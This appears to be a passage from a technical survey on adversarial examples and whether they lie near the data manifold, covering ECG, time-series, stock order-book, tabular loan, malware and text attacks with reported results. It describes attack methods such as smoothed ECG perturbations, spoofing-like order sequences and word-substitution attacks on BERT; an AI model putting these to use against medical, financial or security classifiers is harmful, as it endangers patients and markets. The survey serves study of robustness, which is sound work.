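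BASAR can test these defences without using gradients. Without projection, its average bone-length error against ST-GCN rose from 0.66% to 47.98% after mixed training with SMART, and to 30.68% after TRADES. BASAR could still change the label, but only with skeletons that no longer resembled a possible body. Adversarial motions lay near the manifold when ST-GCN was easy to fool, but after training made it more robust, the ones BASAR found were much further away.

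## Other time series and video

BEAT's distance depends on bone lengths and joint movements, so it does not apply to data without a skeleton. Wang and colleagues name videos and stock prices as its next applications and say each type of data would need its own distance. Heart recordings are an intermediate case, because clinicians know what a heartbeat looks like even though no short list of rules defines one.

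### Smooth changes to heart recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage over time. In *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), Han, Hu and colleagues attacked a network that classifies ECGs by heart rhythm. Their preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), gives the full method and results. They used 8,528 recordings, each 9 to 60 seconds long and labelled as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can lead to strokes), other rhythm or noise. The network had 13 layers and an accuracy of 88%.

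Ordinary PGD created square waves that no heart could produce. Each PGD step moves every voltage up or down by the same amount, regardless of which way the neighboring voltages move. With a budget of 10 units and 20 steps of 1 unit each, many voltages can reach the upper or lower limit. The perturbation can then jump by up to 20 units between neighboring voltages.

Han and colleagues therefore built smoothness into the attack. The attacker chooses a list of numbers θ, one for each sample, and adds a smoothed version of it to the recording:

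$$x'(\theta) = x + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\theta \circledast K_i$$

Each K is a bell-shaped set of weights used to replace a value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The narrowest covers 5 samples and the widest 19. The averaging shrinks a perturbation that alternates between +10 and −10 at every sample to about 0.4, and spreads out a single jump from −10 to +10 so that neighbouring samples differ by at most 3.3. It leaves a slow rise almost unchanged. The attack starts from the PGD perturbation and runs PGD on θ for another 40 steps. The loss includes the smoothing, so the attack searches for perturbations that still fool the network once smoothed.

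This attack changed the network's answer for 74% of the test recordings it had classified correctly. For atrial fibrillation, the attack counted as successful only if the network called the rhythm normal, which is the more dangerous mistake.

Two clinicians, one a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then looked at 250 pairs of original and altered recordings. On average they judged that 246.5 pairs showed the same class, so the alterations had almost never changed the true label. In another test they tried to pick out the adversarial recording from each pair, and succeeded for 95% of the PGD examples and 62% of the smoothed ones. Guessing would give 50%, so if the clinicians guessed whenever they were unsure, they recognised about 90% of the PGD examples and 24% of the smoothed ones. The preprint's description of the smoothed examples as indistinguishable from real recordings is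 slightly too strong.

Han and colleagues also argue that such examples are not rare. They made 1,000 variants of one adversarial recording by adding random noise and smoothing the perturbation again, and the network misclassified all of them. It also misclassified recordings spliced together from two variants. The adversarial examples therefore fill a region around the original signal and are not isolated points. The region may be small, because smoothing reduced the standard deviation of the noise from 5 units to about 1.5, so the variants were close to one another.

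*ECGadv* (2019) supports the choice of smoothness. In an online survey, a smoothness measure matched people's perception of similar curves better than the L2 norm did. Three cardiologists gave every adversarial recording the same label as its original and attributed the small changes to instrument noise. They read the rhythm from the intervals between peaks, and most of the changes were in the valleys.

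Jia and Liao (2025) report that a limit of 10 microvolts is too tight for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the network on any patient's heart recording, because heartbeats differ so much between people. They also argue that clinicians easily dismiss such noise as a technical artefact.

For ECGs, the nearness assumption holds whenever the budget is small, even with smoothing. A weighted average of numbers between −10 and 10 is also between −10 and 10, so the smoothed examples stay within the same limit as the PGD ones. Both kinds are close to a real recording, but the square waves in the PGD examples would essentially never occur in real data. A defence like BEAT would need a distance measure that separates the two kinds, and smoothness is a reasonable start. It is a weaker condition than fixed bone lengths because it constrains the perturbation rather than the resulting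 signal. A slow extra bump between two heartbeats would satisfy it, even if no heart could produce one.

### When a small shift is a large distance

Smoothness limits the shape of a perturbation, but the budget is still based on sample-by-sample differences between the two recordings. These differences can be misleading when an event happens slightly earlier or later. For example, a signal with one heartbeat, X = (0, 5, 0, 0), and the same heartbeat one sample later, Z = (0, 0, 5, 0), differ by 5 in two places, so their L2 distance is √50, or about 7.1. A flat line, which has no heartbeat at all, is only 5 away from X and therefore counts as more similar to X than Z does.

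Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows for such shifts by letting one sample match several samples of the other signal, as long as the matches stay in order. It fills in a table in which each entry is the lowest cost of matching the first i samples of X to the first j samples of Z:

$$\mathrm{cost}(i,j) = |X_i - Z_j| + \text{the smallest of the entries above, to the left and diagonally up-left}$$

For the two heartbeats, the table is:

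| X \ Z | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **5** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **0** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **0** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The DTW distance, the entry in the bottom right corner, is zero. The first sample of X matches the first two of Z, the peaks match each other, and the last two samples of X match the last one of Z. The distance from X to the flat line is still 5, because the peak has to match a zero.

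Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, use dynamic time warping (DTW) distance for attacks and adversarial training. They prove that every signal within a given squared L2 distance of an input X is also within the same DTW distance, but some signals within that DTW distance are farther from X in squared L2 distance. The first part holds because DTW uses the alignment with the smallest total distance, and matching each sample to the one at the same position is one of the alignments it considers. An attacker limited by DTW distance can therefore make every change allowed under the same squared L2 limit, as well as some that it rules out.

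They also found that an L2 budget can be too large. In the WISDM data set, some signals from different classes were no more than 2 apart, while PGD and a simpler gradient attack needed a budget of at least 2 to fool the network on more than 70% of signals. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's tubes overlap for those close signals, and an altered signal may really belong to the other class. They do not report how common such close pairs are in the data set.

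Computing the exact DTW distance at every step of an attack would be slow, since the table has T² entries for signals of length T and the best matching keeps changing. Belkhouja and colleagues instead pick a random matching P at the start and keep it fixed. Alongside a term that pushes the network towards the target class, the attack minimises

$$\alpha_1\,\mathrm{dist}_P(X,X') - \alpha_2\,\mathrm{dist}_{\mathrm{diag}}(X,X')$$

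where dist_P adds up the differences between matched samples and dist_diag does the same with no shift in time. DTW takes the cheapest matching, so its value is never above dist_P, and keeping dist_P small is enough to stay within the budget. If P matches the second sample of X to the third sample of X', for example, the attack moves the peak one sample later. The second term rewards changes that are large in the ordinary sense, which steers the attack towards examples that L2 attacks miss. Different random matchings give different adversarial examples from the same signal.

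Given full knowledge of the network, the attack made it assign the chosen class to every input in the data sets tested. Training on the attack's examples raised accuracy on unaltered heart-sound recordings from 70% to 75%, while every L2-based method lowered accuracy on at least one data set. Networks trained on the attack's examples also resisted PGD well. However, the robustness tests used adversarial examples that had fooled the original network, and an adaptive attacker would build new ones against the trained network.

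A further weakness is that each altered signal in these tests keeps the label of the clean one, which is risky for heart rhythms. Three regular beats, (5, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 5), and three irregular ones, (5, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 5), have a DTW distance of zero, because stretching or shrinking the gap between beats doesn't add to the distance. But cardiologists look for irregular gaps as a sign of atrial fibrillation, the subject of one of the five data sets in the paper's main experiments. Belkhouja and colleagues exclude the most extreme matchings, which limits the stretching but doesn't remove the problem.

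For attacks of this kind, the nearness assumption holds only under DTW. The inequality holds for any measure of distance, so an example within a DTW budget of a real signal is within that budget of the manifold. In L2, the example can be far from the clean signal, and the inequality no longer guarantees that it is near the manifold. It may still be near, since a heartbeat that comes slightly later is an ordinary heartbeat. Measuring the distance to the clean signal, as BEAT does, would not show whether it is.

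### Stock prices

Dynamic time warping (DTW) would be a poor distance measure for prices because it tolerates small shifts in time. Such a shift doesn't change what a heartbeat means, but a trader who learns of a price jump a moment late has missed it. Prices also have no fixed constraint like bone length, so almost any path is possible, and the limits on an attacker come from the market itself.

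*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) studies models that predict short-term price movements from the order book, the exchange's list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. Each input covers one minute and consists of 6,000 snapshots, each reduced to the average of the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares on offer. The model predicts whether this average will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

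An attacker can influence the input by placing their own orders, which the exchange passes on to everyone. They can add only whole numbers of shares at the prices already listed, and the average can't leave the range of those prices. Goldblum and colleagues simulated each order staying in the book until someone trades at its price, and limited the attacker to $100,000 of capital. The table shows the results for a network with four hidden layers. Without an attack, its accuracy is only slightly better than the 33.3% expected from guessing, as is normal for this task.

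| Stock | Accuracy, no attack | With random orders | Under attack | Average capital needed | Share of the order book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 36.56% | 33.12% | 7.22% | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| General Electric | 36.87% | 33.65% | 9.87% | $23,853 | 0.4% |
| Nvidia | 35.69% | 34.39% | 27.60% | $49,556 | 2.4% |

The random orders, with a budget of more than $2 million, did much less damage than the attack, so the network tolerated noise but not well-placed orders. Most of the attacker's orders never went through, and the average cost was below one dollar. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 at the time, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer of them were traded. Each share therefore had a larger effect on the average, and rounding to whole shares made the attack much less precise.

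Goldblum and colleagues point out that these attacks are unrealistic because the attacker knows the model and the right answer, and chooses the first orders of the minute knowing how the minute will end. A real attacker needs a universal perturbation, a fixed sequence of orders computed from past data that works whatever the market does next. One such sequence, built on the four-layer network for Ford, added only 0.8% to the order book. It produced the attacker's chosen prediction for 36.10% of the inputs that the network had correctly classified as something else. It worked better, at 40.46%, on a different type of network that had been harder to fool with gradient attacks. This suggests that the second network had resisted those attacks because its gradients were obfuscated, not because it was robust.

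The sequences resembled spoofing, a form of fraud in which traders fake supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. Spoofing has been illegal in the United States since 2010. To make the model predict a fall, the attacker places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders, which imitates downward momentum.

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) considers an attacker who manipulates the data stream that reaches a trading program. The attacker needs access to the stream but doesn't have to place orders, so the exchange's rules don't constrain the attack. A single small pattern, computed from known market data, misled three prediction models.

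In both cases the perturbed input is close to the clean one. If the attacker's orders make up 0.4% of the book at some moment and are 10 cents from the average price, they move that average by about 0.04 cents. The inequality applies, but it shows little if real prices can follow almost any path, because the data then fill most of the space and every input, adversarial or not, is near the manifold. Neither paper tests whether the altered series are *probable*, which BEAT would require.

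Prices also raise a problem with the definition of an adversarial example, because the true label is a future event. In the simulation by Goldblum and colleagues, other traders do not react to the attacker's orders. In a real market, programs fooled by the attacker might start selling and cause the fall they predicted. The label would then have changed along with the input, and the prediction would be correct.

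### Video

Unlike prices, videos clearly take up a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. A clip of 100 frames with 224 by 224 pixels has about 15 million numbers, and almost every choice of them gives static. But nobody can write down which choices give a real scene. Objects keep their shape and don't vanish, much as bones keep their length, but checking this would require a learned model to find the objects in the pixels, and an attacker could exploit that model's errors.

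Diao and colleagues concede that BASAR needs an explicit description of the manifold, which is not always feasible for data such as video. They propose training a model on a large collection of videos and using it for the projection step. They avoided a learned model for skeletal motion because it means building and training a second system before the attack can begin. Wang and colleagues give the same reason for using explicit rules in BEAT.

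Learned video models have improved greatly since those papers appeared, and by 2025 the best could generate short, realistic clips. An attacker could search the latent space of such a generator, as Lin and colleagues did with StyleGAN, and the results would probably look more natural than noise added to the pixels. Projecting a clip onto the learned manifold is harder, and a generator that makes convincing clips can still fail at it, because the model must reproduce one particular clip with an error smaller than the perturbation. The autoencoder in the dimpled manifold experiments was far too inaccurate for this, even on single photographs.

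The projection would also have to treat the clip as a whole. If an attacker brightens every second frame by 8/255 and darkens the others by the same amount, each frame is still a plausible photograph. A model of single images would not detect the change, but the clip flickers in a way that hardly any real video does. By contrast, moving the camera by one pixel can change most of the pixel values in every frame and still produce an ordinary video. Pixel distance is a poor measure of realism in both cases, for the same reason as with a late heartbeat.

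The inequality still applies to video attacks with a small pixel budget. Outside that case, neither the BEAT paper nor the BASAR paper tests the nearness assumption on video. Wang and colleagues contrast video with skeletal motion, where they say the body's dynamics keep adversarial examples on or near the manifold.

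## Tabular records and software

A video is still a video after an attacker slightly changes every pixel, but a loan application with every field slightly changed is usually not one that could exist. Records in a table mix amounts of money with categories, whole numbers and fields computed from other fields, so most combinations of values are impossible. Software poses a different problem, because an attacker can change a program as much as they like provided it still works.

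### Why valid records do not form a smooth manifold

Suppose a lender offers loans over 36 or 60 months. Each application has seven fields: the amount L, the monthly interest rate R, the term T in months, the monthly instalment I, the applicant's monthly income, their monthly payments on existing debts, and their debt-to-income ratio, which is the debt payments divided by the income. The instalment follows a formula that Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give for data from the loan platform Lending Club:

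$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}$$

Suppose an applicant for a 36-month loan earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,000 a month on other debts, so their debt-to-income ratio is 0.20. If the term is scaled so that 36 months is 0 and 60 months is 1, an attack like PGD might raise the scaled term by 0.05 and lower the ratio by 0.05, giving a term of 37.2 months and a ratio of 0.15. The lender doesn't offer a 37.2-month term, and the new ratio contradicts the income and debts in the same record.

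The applicant could lower the ratio to 0.15 by reducing their debt payments to $750, a modest change to two fields. But the nearest valid change to the term is from 36 to 60 months, which is 20 times as large as the attack's step and also lowers the instalment to $222.44.

For a given term, four fields can vary freely and the formulas fix the other two. The valid records therefore lie on two curved, four-dimensional sheets in a seven-dimensional space, one for each term, with no valid records between them. Strictly, each sheet is a fine grid of points, because money comes in whole cents. Adding fields for the applicant's state (50 values) and the loan's purpose (ten values) would increase the number of sheets to 1,000.

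By the distance inequality, an impossible record within a small budget is still close to a real one. That closeness doesn't help the attacker if the lender's software rejects the record, and the defender can't use it to identify which *valid* records will fool the classifier.

### Attacks that obey the rules

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues wrote down rules for four data sets from finance and computer security. Some rules fix a field that the attacker can't change or limit its range, and others relate several fields. Each rule becomes a penalty that is zero when a record obeys it and grows with the violation. For example, the rule that a ratio must equal debts divided by income becomes the absolute difference between the two, which is 0.05 for the altered application above. Their first attack, C-PGD, subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD maximises:

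$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)-\sum_i \mathrm{penalty}(x+\delta,\omega_i)$$

where ω_i is the i-th rule. The second attack, MoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm. It starts from many copies of the original record, repeatedly combines and mutates them, and keeps the versions that do best on three goals: a wrong classification, a small change and no broken rules.

The table shows results against neural networks for credit scoring and for detecting botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Each figure is a percentage of the original records. "Valid" means the attack found a record within the budget that obeys every rule, and "both" means such a record also fooled the network.

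| Attack | Loans: fooled | Loans: valid | Loans: both | Botnets: fooled | Botnets: valid | Botnets: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, then repair by a solver | 0 | 2.43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C-PGD | 22.03 | 61.68 | 9.85 | 17.57 | 0 | 0 |
| MoEvA2 | 99.90 | 100 | 97.48 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the second row, a mathematical solver took the output of PGD and looked for a nearby record that obeyed the rules. On the botnet data it always found one, and the network always classified it correctly. But moving every input to a nearby valid record, known as projection, would not stop all attacks, because it leaves records that are already valid unchanged. MoEvA2 searched among the valid records from the start and fooled the same network every time.

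In the loan experiments, Simonetto and colleagues scaled every field to run from 0 to 1 and allowed only small changes, up to an L2 distance of 0.2. They encoded each category as a group of yes/no fields, exactly one of which is "yes", so changing a category takes a step of √2, or about 1.41. The attacks therefore couldn't change any category, and the 97.48% success rate comes from changing other fields while staying on a single sheet.

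Later attacks found more valid errors. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) improved the gradient attack C-PGD by adjusting the step size during the search and recomputing any field that a formula determines. Against a network called TabTransformer, C-PGD left accuracy on the loan data at its original 69.5%, while the improved attack lowered it to 27.1%. Adding MoEvA2 lowered it further, to 7.9%. As with images, a model's published robustness can be mostly due to the weakness of the attack used to test it.

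### TabularBench and its successors

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used this combined attack to compare more than 200 models on five data sets. They attacked only records from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as bad loans or phishing addresses, so accuracy means the share of those records that a model classifies correctly. The table compares an attack that is not constrained by the rules with one that is. Any invalid record counts as a failed attack.

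| Data and network | No attack | Attack ignoring rules | Attack obeying rules | Attack obeying rules, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| Phishing, TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% | 91.8% |
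| Botnets, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 94.0% |

A bank that tested its loan model only with the first attack would find it perfectly robust, but the second attack makes the model miss most of the bad loans it would otherwise catch.

Adversarial training helped a great deal in most of these cases, but the accuracy figures can overstate the benefit. After adversarial training, TabNet caught 91.8% of phishing addresses under attack, but a model that flagged every address as phishing would catch 100%. TabNet's accuracy without an attack, on phishing and legitimate addresses together, fell from 94.6% to 70.0%. Half of the addresses are legitimate, so it must have flagged about 59% of the legitimate ones as phishing.

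*FraudBench* (2026) applies constrained attacks to financial data and measures how conclusions about robustness change with the evaluation protocol. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) compares HopSkipJump, a black-box attack designed for images, with and without rules. The attack without rules left one categorical field with about 800 records in every category, quite unlike the original distribution. Adding rules kept the table's structure intact and took little extra computing time. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) writes every rule as an inequality and defines the attack as the smallest L2 change that satisfies them all.

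### Cost instead of distance

All these attacks still limit the distance between the original record and the altered one, although it is not obvious what distance between two records means. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) ask whether changing a payment from $200 to $201, or sending it from an iPhone instead of an Android phone, would be imperceptible. They consider the question ill-defined and often irrelevant, since a fraudster cares about what a change costs and what it earns.

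They replace the distance with a cost c(x, x′) and require that it stay within the attacker's budget. Costs need not be symmetric. For instance, a new social-media account can be made to look older only by buying an old one, while making an old account look new might cost nothing. Some attackers weigh the cost against the gain g, the money that a successful attack brings in, and go ahead only if the profit reaches a margin τ:

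$$g(x') - c(x,x') \ge \tau$$

An attacker who stands to gain $200 and wants a profit of at least $50 can spend up to $150. With a gain of $2,000, they can spend up to $1,950. A defence with one fixed budget for all records would probably protect the small payments too much or the large ones too little.

Kireev and colleagues also drop the requirement that the true label stay the same, so some of these attacks are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. If a borrower can cheaply obtain a loan they would otherwise be refused, the lender has a problem whatever the correct label is.

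On a set of card transactions, the attacker could change the type of card, the email domain and the type of device. With a budget of $10, the attacker fooled the classifiers on 45.32% of transactions, averaged over three kinds of model. This rose to 56.57% with $30 and 68.20% with no limit. Successful attacks against TabNet made an average profit of $125. The researchers estimated the costs themselves and treated the fields that an attacker could change as independent of one another. Their method therefore includes prices but largely leaves out the relations between fields that Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues studied.

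Distance may still matter when people check the records. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues cite work with a major bank to argue that staff could catch conspicuous changes, so they keep an L2 budget. They concede that nobody had compared such distance measures with human judgement. Kireev and colleagues would instead reduce the attacker's gain by the expected loss from being caught.

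### Programs and their features

A malware detector usually computes a list of features from a program, such as the size of the file's parts or which system functions it refers to, and then classifies the list. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains these lists, from the problem space, which contains the programs. The loan attacks above operate in feature space, but a malware author has to produce an actual program.

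Computing features from a program is easy, but the reverse may be impossible. Many programs can share one feature list, and a plausible list may belong to no working program. A small gradient step in feature space may therefore not match any change that an attacker could make. Changes in problem space, such as edits to the program itself, also alter features in ways the attacker did not seek but can't avoid. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. Similarly, but harmlessly, an applicant in the loan example who switches to 60 months also changes the instalment.

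Malware also has no natural limit on the size of the perturbation. A malicious program stays malicious as long as it does the same harm, however much the rest of it changes, and it need not resemble the original because nobody compares the two. With images, the true label sets a limit, because changing a photograph of a cat too much turns it into a picture of something else.

The distance inequality then gives no useful guarantee. If a change switches k yes/no features, its L2 length is √k, which is 20 for 400 features. The altered program is therefore at most 20 away from the nearest real program, a weak bound when the main tests on malware allowed changes of only 0.2 or 0.5. It may be much closer, because programs vary widely and many of them share features, but someone would have to measure that.

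In TabularBench's malware results, every undefended network kept at least 93% accuracy under an attack with an L2 budget of 0.5. If the features run from 0 to 1, as in the same group's earlier paper, switching even one yes/no feature exceeds this budget. Simonetto and colleagues describe the models as completely robust, but they tested only small changes in feature space, and a malware author has no reason to stay within that limit. Even with a budget of 0.2, the MoEvA2 attack had succeeded on 39.30% of malware samples against a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

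### Defending against a set of allowed changes

For records and programs, a defender needs to specify what an attacker can do. Let A(x) be the set of versions of x that the attacker could actually produce and afford. Adversarial training then becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in A(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\right]$$

This is the usual formula with the norm ball replaced by A(x). The maximum is harder to find because gradient steps can't move a record from one category to another. Kireev and colleagues therefore train on a larger, continuous set that contains A(x), in which a device can be half phone and half laptop. A classifier that was right throughout the larger set would also be right on every allowed record, but training on impossible records can reduce accuracy.

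Certification proves that no allowed change alters the classification, whereas training only makes errors harder to find. Sometimes a computer can certify a classification by checking every case. If an attacker can choose among 4 card types, 60 email domains and 10 devices, there are only 2,400 versions of a transaction to check. The proof holds only if these include every version the attacker could produce. With continuous fields or thousands of features, checking every version is impossible, so the defender needs a bound instead. For decision trees, a bound is easier to compute when each field has its own independent limit, but Kireev and colleagues object that such limits ignore the total cost of changing several fields.

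The simplest defence is to ignore every field that the attacker can change, which makes A(x) irrelevant. Kireev and colleagues used this as a baseline. For detecting automated Twitter accounts, accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so they saw no room for a better defence there. For card fraud it fell from 75.5% to 68.5%, and for home loans from 68.0% to 55.6%, where guessing gives 50.1%. Similarly, a malware detector that relied only on features a program needs to do harm would resist attacks of any size, if enough such features exist.

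Training a model against the wrong kind of attacker can leave it open to profitable attacks. On the card data, models trained against a fixed budget stopped attackers who spent no more than that, but left high profits for those who spent far more. On the home loans, some models trained this way increased the profits of attackers who adjusted their spending to the expected gain. Training against profit-seeking attackers worked better against them and about as well against attackers with a fixed budget.

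Adding rules is less convincing as a defence. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues gave the classifier extra yes/no fields, each recording whether exactly one of two other fields was above its average. The attacker had to keep these fields consistent, and MoEvA2's success on loans fell from 97.48% to 80.43%. But the attacker can recompute the extra fields after each change. The researchers chose this rule partly because it has no gradient, so some of the benefit may come from making the search harder, as with obfuscated gradients. The attack also needed about eight times as many rounds to fool the defended network roughly 80% of the time, which suggests that it was slower but still effective.

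### Are the valid records a manifold after all?

Among records with the same categories, the rules largely define a manifold of valid records. Loan applications with a 36-month term, for example, form a smooth surface, apart from the rounding to cents, and an attacker can take small steps along it. The repair step in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* moves a record back to the valid set, much as BASAR restores a skeleton's bone lengths.

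Valid loans have terms of 36 or 60 months, so they lie on separate sheets, and the manifold assumption fails between them. A term of 48 months is equally far from both valid values, so it has no single nearest one, and no smooth path connects the two. The rules that define valid records can also be too strict or too loose. For the loan data, analysts took the limits on each field from the most extreme values in the training set, so a genuine applicant with a higher income than anyone in that set would count as invalid. For malware, they had only seven rules relating 24,222 features, which can't ensure that a list of features belongs to a working program.

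Many valid records are improbable, just as a body can take many poses that no one ever takes. Someone who earns $1 million a month could apply for a $1,000 loan over five years without breaking any rule. An adversarial record that obeys all the rules lies on the manifold they define, so the nearness assumption holds by definition. But the record can still be far from every record the lender has seen, so there is no reason to expect a defence like BEAT, which prepares a classifier for inputs close to its training data, to work on it.

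## Text

Text is entirely discrete, whereas a loan application also contains quantities such as income, which can change by a cent. The smallest possible edit to a sentence replaces one character or word, and it may reverse the meaning. To claim that adversarial texts lie near the data manifold, researchers must first choose a space in which to measure distance. They have used three: the strings themselves, the vectors that a model stores for single words, and the vectors it computes for whole texts.

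### Distance between strings

The edit distance between two sentences is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "The film was good" and "The film was not good" are one edit apart but have opposite meanings. "I enjoyed this movie" means almost the same as the first sentence but is four edits away from it, the maximum for two four-word sentences.

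The distance inequality still holds, since a text made by applying k edits to a real one is at most k edits from the nearest real text. But Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare distances with the gap between classes, which is a single edit for film reviews, so even one edit can change the true label. Real texts are separate points, so the set they form has no tangent or perpendicular directions and is a manifold only in the trivial sense of having dimension zero.

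In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out that text has no clear counterpart to an imperceptible change in an image. They propose four constraints instead of a single distance measure. Depending on the purpose of the attack, the altered text may have to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, or avoid looking altered.

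### How many attacks preserve the meaning

Morris and colleagues checked two well-known attacks, TextFooler and the Genetic Attack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake. In one of TextFooler's results, a "riveting" and "romantic ride" became a "baffling" and "sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, but most readers would also judge the new wording negative.

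Judges rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the Genetic Attack, both below the minimum of 4 set by Morris and colleagues. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the Genetic Attack's had more errors than the originals.

They then ran TextFooler with stricter limits, raising the minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of a word and its replacement from 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) to 0.9 (about 26 degrees). They also required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the sentence vectors, and no new grammatical errors. The table shows the results against BERT, a widely used language model, trained for five tasks. The last two tasks are to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and nobody rated meaning for them.

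| Data | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The limit on word vectors mattered most. Removing it raised success again to between 52.9% and 87.1%, whereas removing the grammar check added less than two percentage points. Most of the original attack's success therefore came from replacement words that were not close enough in meaning to the originals.

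Some of the remaining examples are convincing. BERT changed its answer from negative to positive when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films", which no reader would take as praise. So adversarial texts in the strict sense exist, but at least for these two attacks, they are much rarer than the published success rates suggested. Both attacks are still used as benchmarks, for instance in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), so some of the robustness that newer defences report may be robustness to texts whose meaning has changed.

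### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then looks up each token's vector, or embedding, in a table. GPT-2, for example, has 50,257 tokens with 768 numbers each. Distances between tokens can then be measured, and many papers assume that the embeddings lie on a smooth manifold.

In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) devised a statistical test of whether token embeddings lie on a manifold. For each token, they count how many others lie within a distance r. On a d-dimensional manifold, this count grows in proportion to r^d, the rule that Pope and colleagues used for photographs, so plotting its logarithm against the logarithm of r gives a straight line with slope d. If the slope changes significantly at some radius (p below 0.001), the test rejects the manifold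 hypothesis at that token.

A second test allows for thickness. A narrow strip of paper looks two-dimensional from close up and one-dimensional from further away, so its slope falls from 2 to 1. Robinson and colleagues call the general form of this structure a fibre bundle and prove that its slope can only decrease with distance, so a significant increase rules out a fibre bundle. The table gives the number of tokens at which each hypothesis failed.

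| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected | 0.1% of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 50 |

The last column gives the number of rejections expected by chance at a threshold of 0.001 if every neighbourhood were smooth. Three of the four counts are close to it. Robinson and colleagues say that their p-values account for multiple testing. If that applies only to the smallest p-value for each model and not to the counts, the number of rejections is weak evidence. The smallest p-values are stronger evidence. Llemma's is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Even if that value is uncorrected, a set of 32,016 independent tests would produce one that small by chance only about once in 6,000 repetitions.

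Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection can also mean that the manifold exists but curves sharply near that token. Their other argument is that the estimated dimension varies greatly between tokens. In GPT-2, at small distances, the middle half of the estimates runs from 20 to 531. Such variation would rule out a single manifold, but not a union of manifolds like the one Brown and colleagues propose for images.

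Much of this variation now looks like an artefact. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, traces it to vectors that are shorter than the rest. Suppose that most vectors have length 1, a few hundred have length 0.75, and all point in unrelated directions. Any two long vectors are then about 1.41 apart, but each is only about 1.25 from every short one. As the radius around a long vector passes 1.25, hundreds of neighbours appear almost at once, which looks like a very high dimension.

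Quemy ran Robinson and colleagues' test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, before and after removing the shortest tenth of the vectors. The removal lowered the median estimated dimension at small distances from 507 to 41. The number of formal rejections hardly changed, falling from three to two, and chance alone would produce about four at the threshold of 0.001. Across eleven models, including recent ones such as K3 and GLM-4.7, most estimates after the removal were between about 10 and 20, though Qwen 3.8-27B's was 74. So the embeddings may well lie near something low-dimensional, with a few odd tokens that Quemy doesn't explain.

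The geometry of token embeddings matters less for adversarial text than it seems. An attacker who types text can only use tokens from the embedding table, so every vector the model looks up is one of those embeddings. This holds for both gibberish and newspaper articles. Whether a text is unusual depends on the sequence of tokens, and single embeddings contain no information about that.

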